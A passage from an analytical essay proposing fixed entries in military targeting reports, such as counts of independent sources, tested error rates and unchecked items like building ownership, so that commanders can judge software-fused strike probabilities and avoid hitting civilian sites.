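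The tested error rate has to come from similar sites in similar conditions, and the number of cases should appear beside it. Twelve errors in 40 cases are consistent with a true error rate of roughly 17 to 47 per cent. That range is wide, but it is enough to discredit a claim to be right 98.6 per cent of the time. If there has been no suitable test, the entry should read "never tested on sites like this" rather than give an average from a different region, which would look more informative but could be much more misleading.

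Analysts should list the checks they have not made and roughly how long each would take. Heuer warned that people tend to forget about evidence missing from a file instead of lowering their confidence to allow for it. An entry such as "Owner not checked, ten minutes" would give the commander a specific check to ask for.

The opening probability must already account for all six entries. For the warehouse, accounting for copying, the doubtful link and the age of the post reduces the probability from 98.6 per cent to 12 per cent, before considering the furniture company. If a report printed the higher figure above a list of caveats, the commander would have to work out how much to lower it. Some commanders would ignore the caveats and others would overreact to them, much as the language models did when researchers added a note about copied news stories.

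### How much of this is new

Many of these entries have counterparts in existing rules or advice. Under ICD 203, analysts must describe the quality of their sources and methods, explain their uncertainties, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. Voss suggests that commanders ask how accurate each piece of intelligence is, what else could explain it and what other intelligence could disprove the assessment. According to Just Security, American targeting doctrine already requires current data and a review of all sources, so staff should not simply accept a label inherited from a database.

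Voss's questions and the nine standards she lists do not specifically call for a count of independent origins or a tested error rate for similar sites. Analysts could describe every source accurately and still leave a commander thinking that four accounts had independently confirmed a claim. They could also describe how software works without revealing how often it has been wrong. Both gaps matter more when software fuses the reports, because it can combine far more than an officer could trace back by hand.

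Voss's approach also differs in relying on commanders to press for answers when a report does not contain them. This works best when they have time and already suspect a problem. Fixed entries would require analysts to supply the answers, or admit that they had none, before anyone asked.

A form with fixed entries can show that nobody has checked who owns a building, but someone still has to insist on finding out, so forms can't replace people whose job is to disagree. According to Defense One, some of the civilian-protection staff acted as a red team that pushed back on proposed strikes.

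### Whether it would slow urgent decisions

Opponents of the presumption of civilian status have long worried that it would make attackers hesitate. According to another post in the Articles of War series, the old Manual reflected a fear that enemies would exploit such a presumption by hiding among civilians, which could put more civilians in danger. Much the same objection applies to a report that draws attention to every doubt, because enemies could plant contrary evidence, such as a false business listing, to delay an attack.

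When the Pentagon adopted the presumption, its general counsel, Caroline Krass, stressed that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment of what they knew (Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*). Voss also warns that in a large war, many requests for more intelligence would go unanswered because there would be too few drones, satellites and analysts.

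Reading the six entries would not take long. At 30 seconds per report, one officer could read the entries for 1,000 reports in a little over eight hours, and five officers could do it in less than two. Software could fill in the dates and count the known copies as evidence arrived, and staff could prepare the error rates before a war. Most of the delay would come from the checks that the entries prompted, but the law already requires those checks when they are feasible.

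If a check is not feasible, "not checked" is an acceptable entry. In Kabul, where the strike cell believed an attack was close, a few lines could have shown that nobody had established who owned the car or whose office it had visited. The commander could still have decided to fire, but would have known how much of the case depended on the original link. Urgency is a poor excuse for leaving an entry blank when the target is a fixed site on a list that planners prepared years in advance.

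Caution can also help the attacker, because a missile that hits a school could have hit a military target instead. Schmitt and Jensen (2026) argue in *Law as "Friction"* that people who see legal compliance merely as a constraint misjudge its effects in war. Central Command told Hegseth's staff that the civilian-protection programme had "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal".

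A more serious risk is that officers would learn to skip the entries if every report contained the same six warnings, as they may have learned to dismiss alerts about old records. Analysts could reduce this risk by writing entries specific to the site and highlighting the one that would change the probability most. Analysts might also treat a completed form as proof that they had done enough, which would make a weak identification easier to defend but no more accurate.

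An army could test whether the benefits outweigh these problems during its trial on sites of known function. It could give half the reviewers the probability alone and the other half the full report, with the same time limit, then compare how many civilian buildings each group approved and how many military ones it rejected. A useful report would reduce approvals of civilian buildings much more than approvals of military ones. If it reduced both equally, it would only have made reviewers more hesitant.
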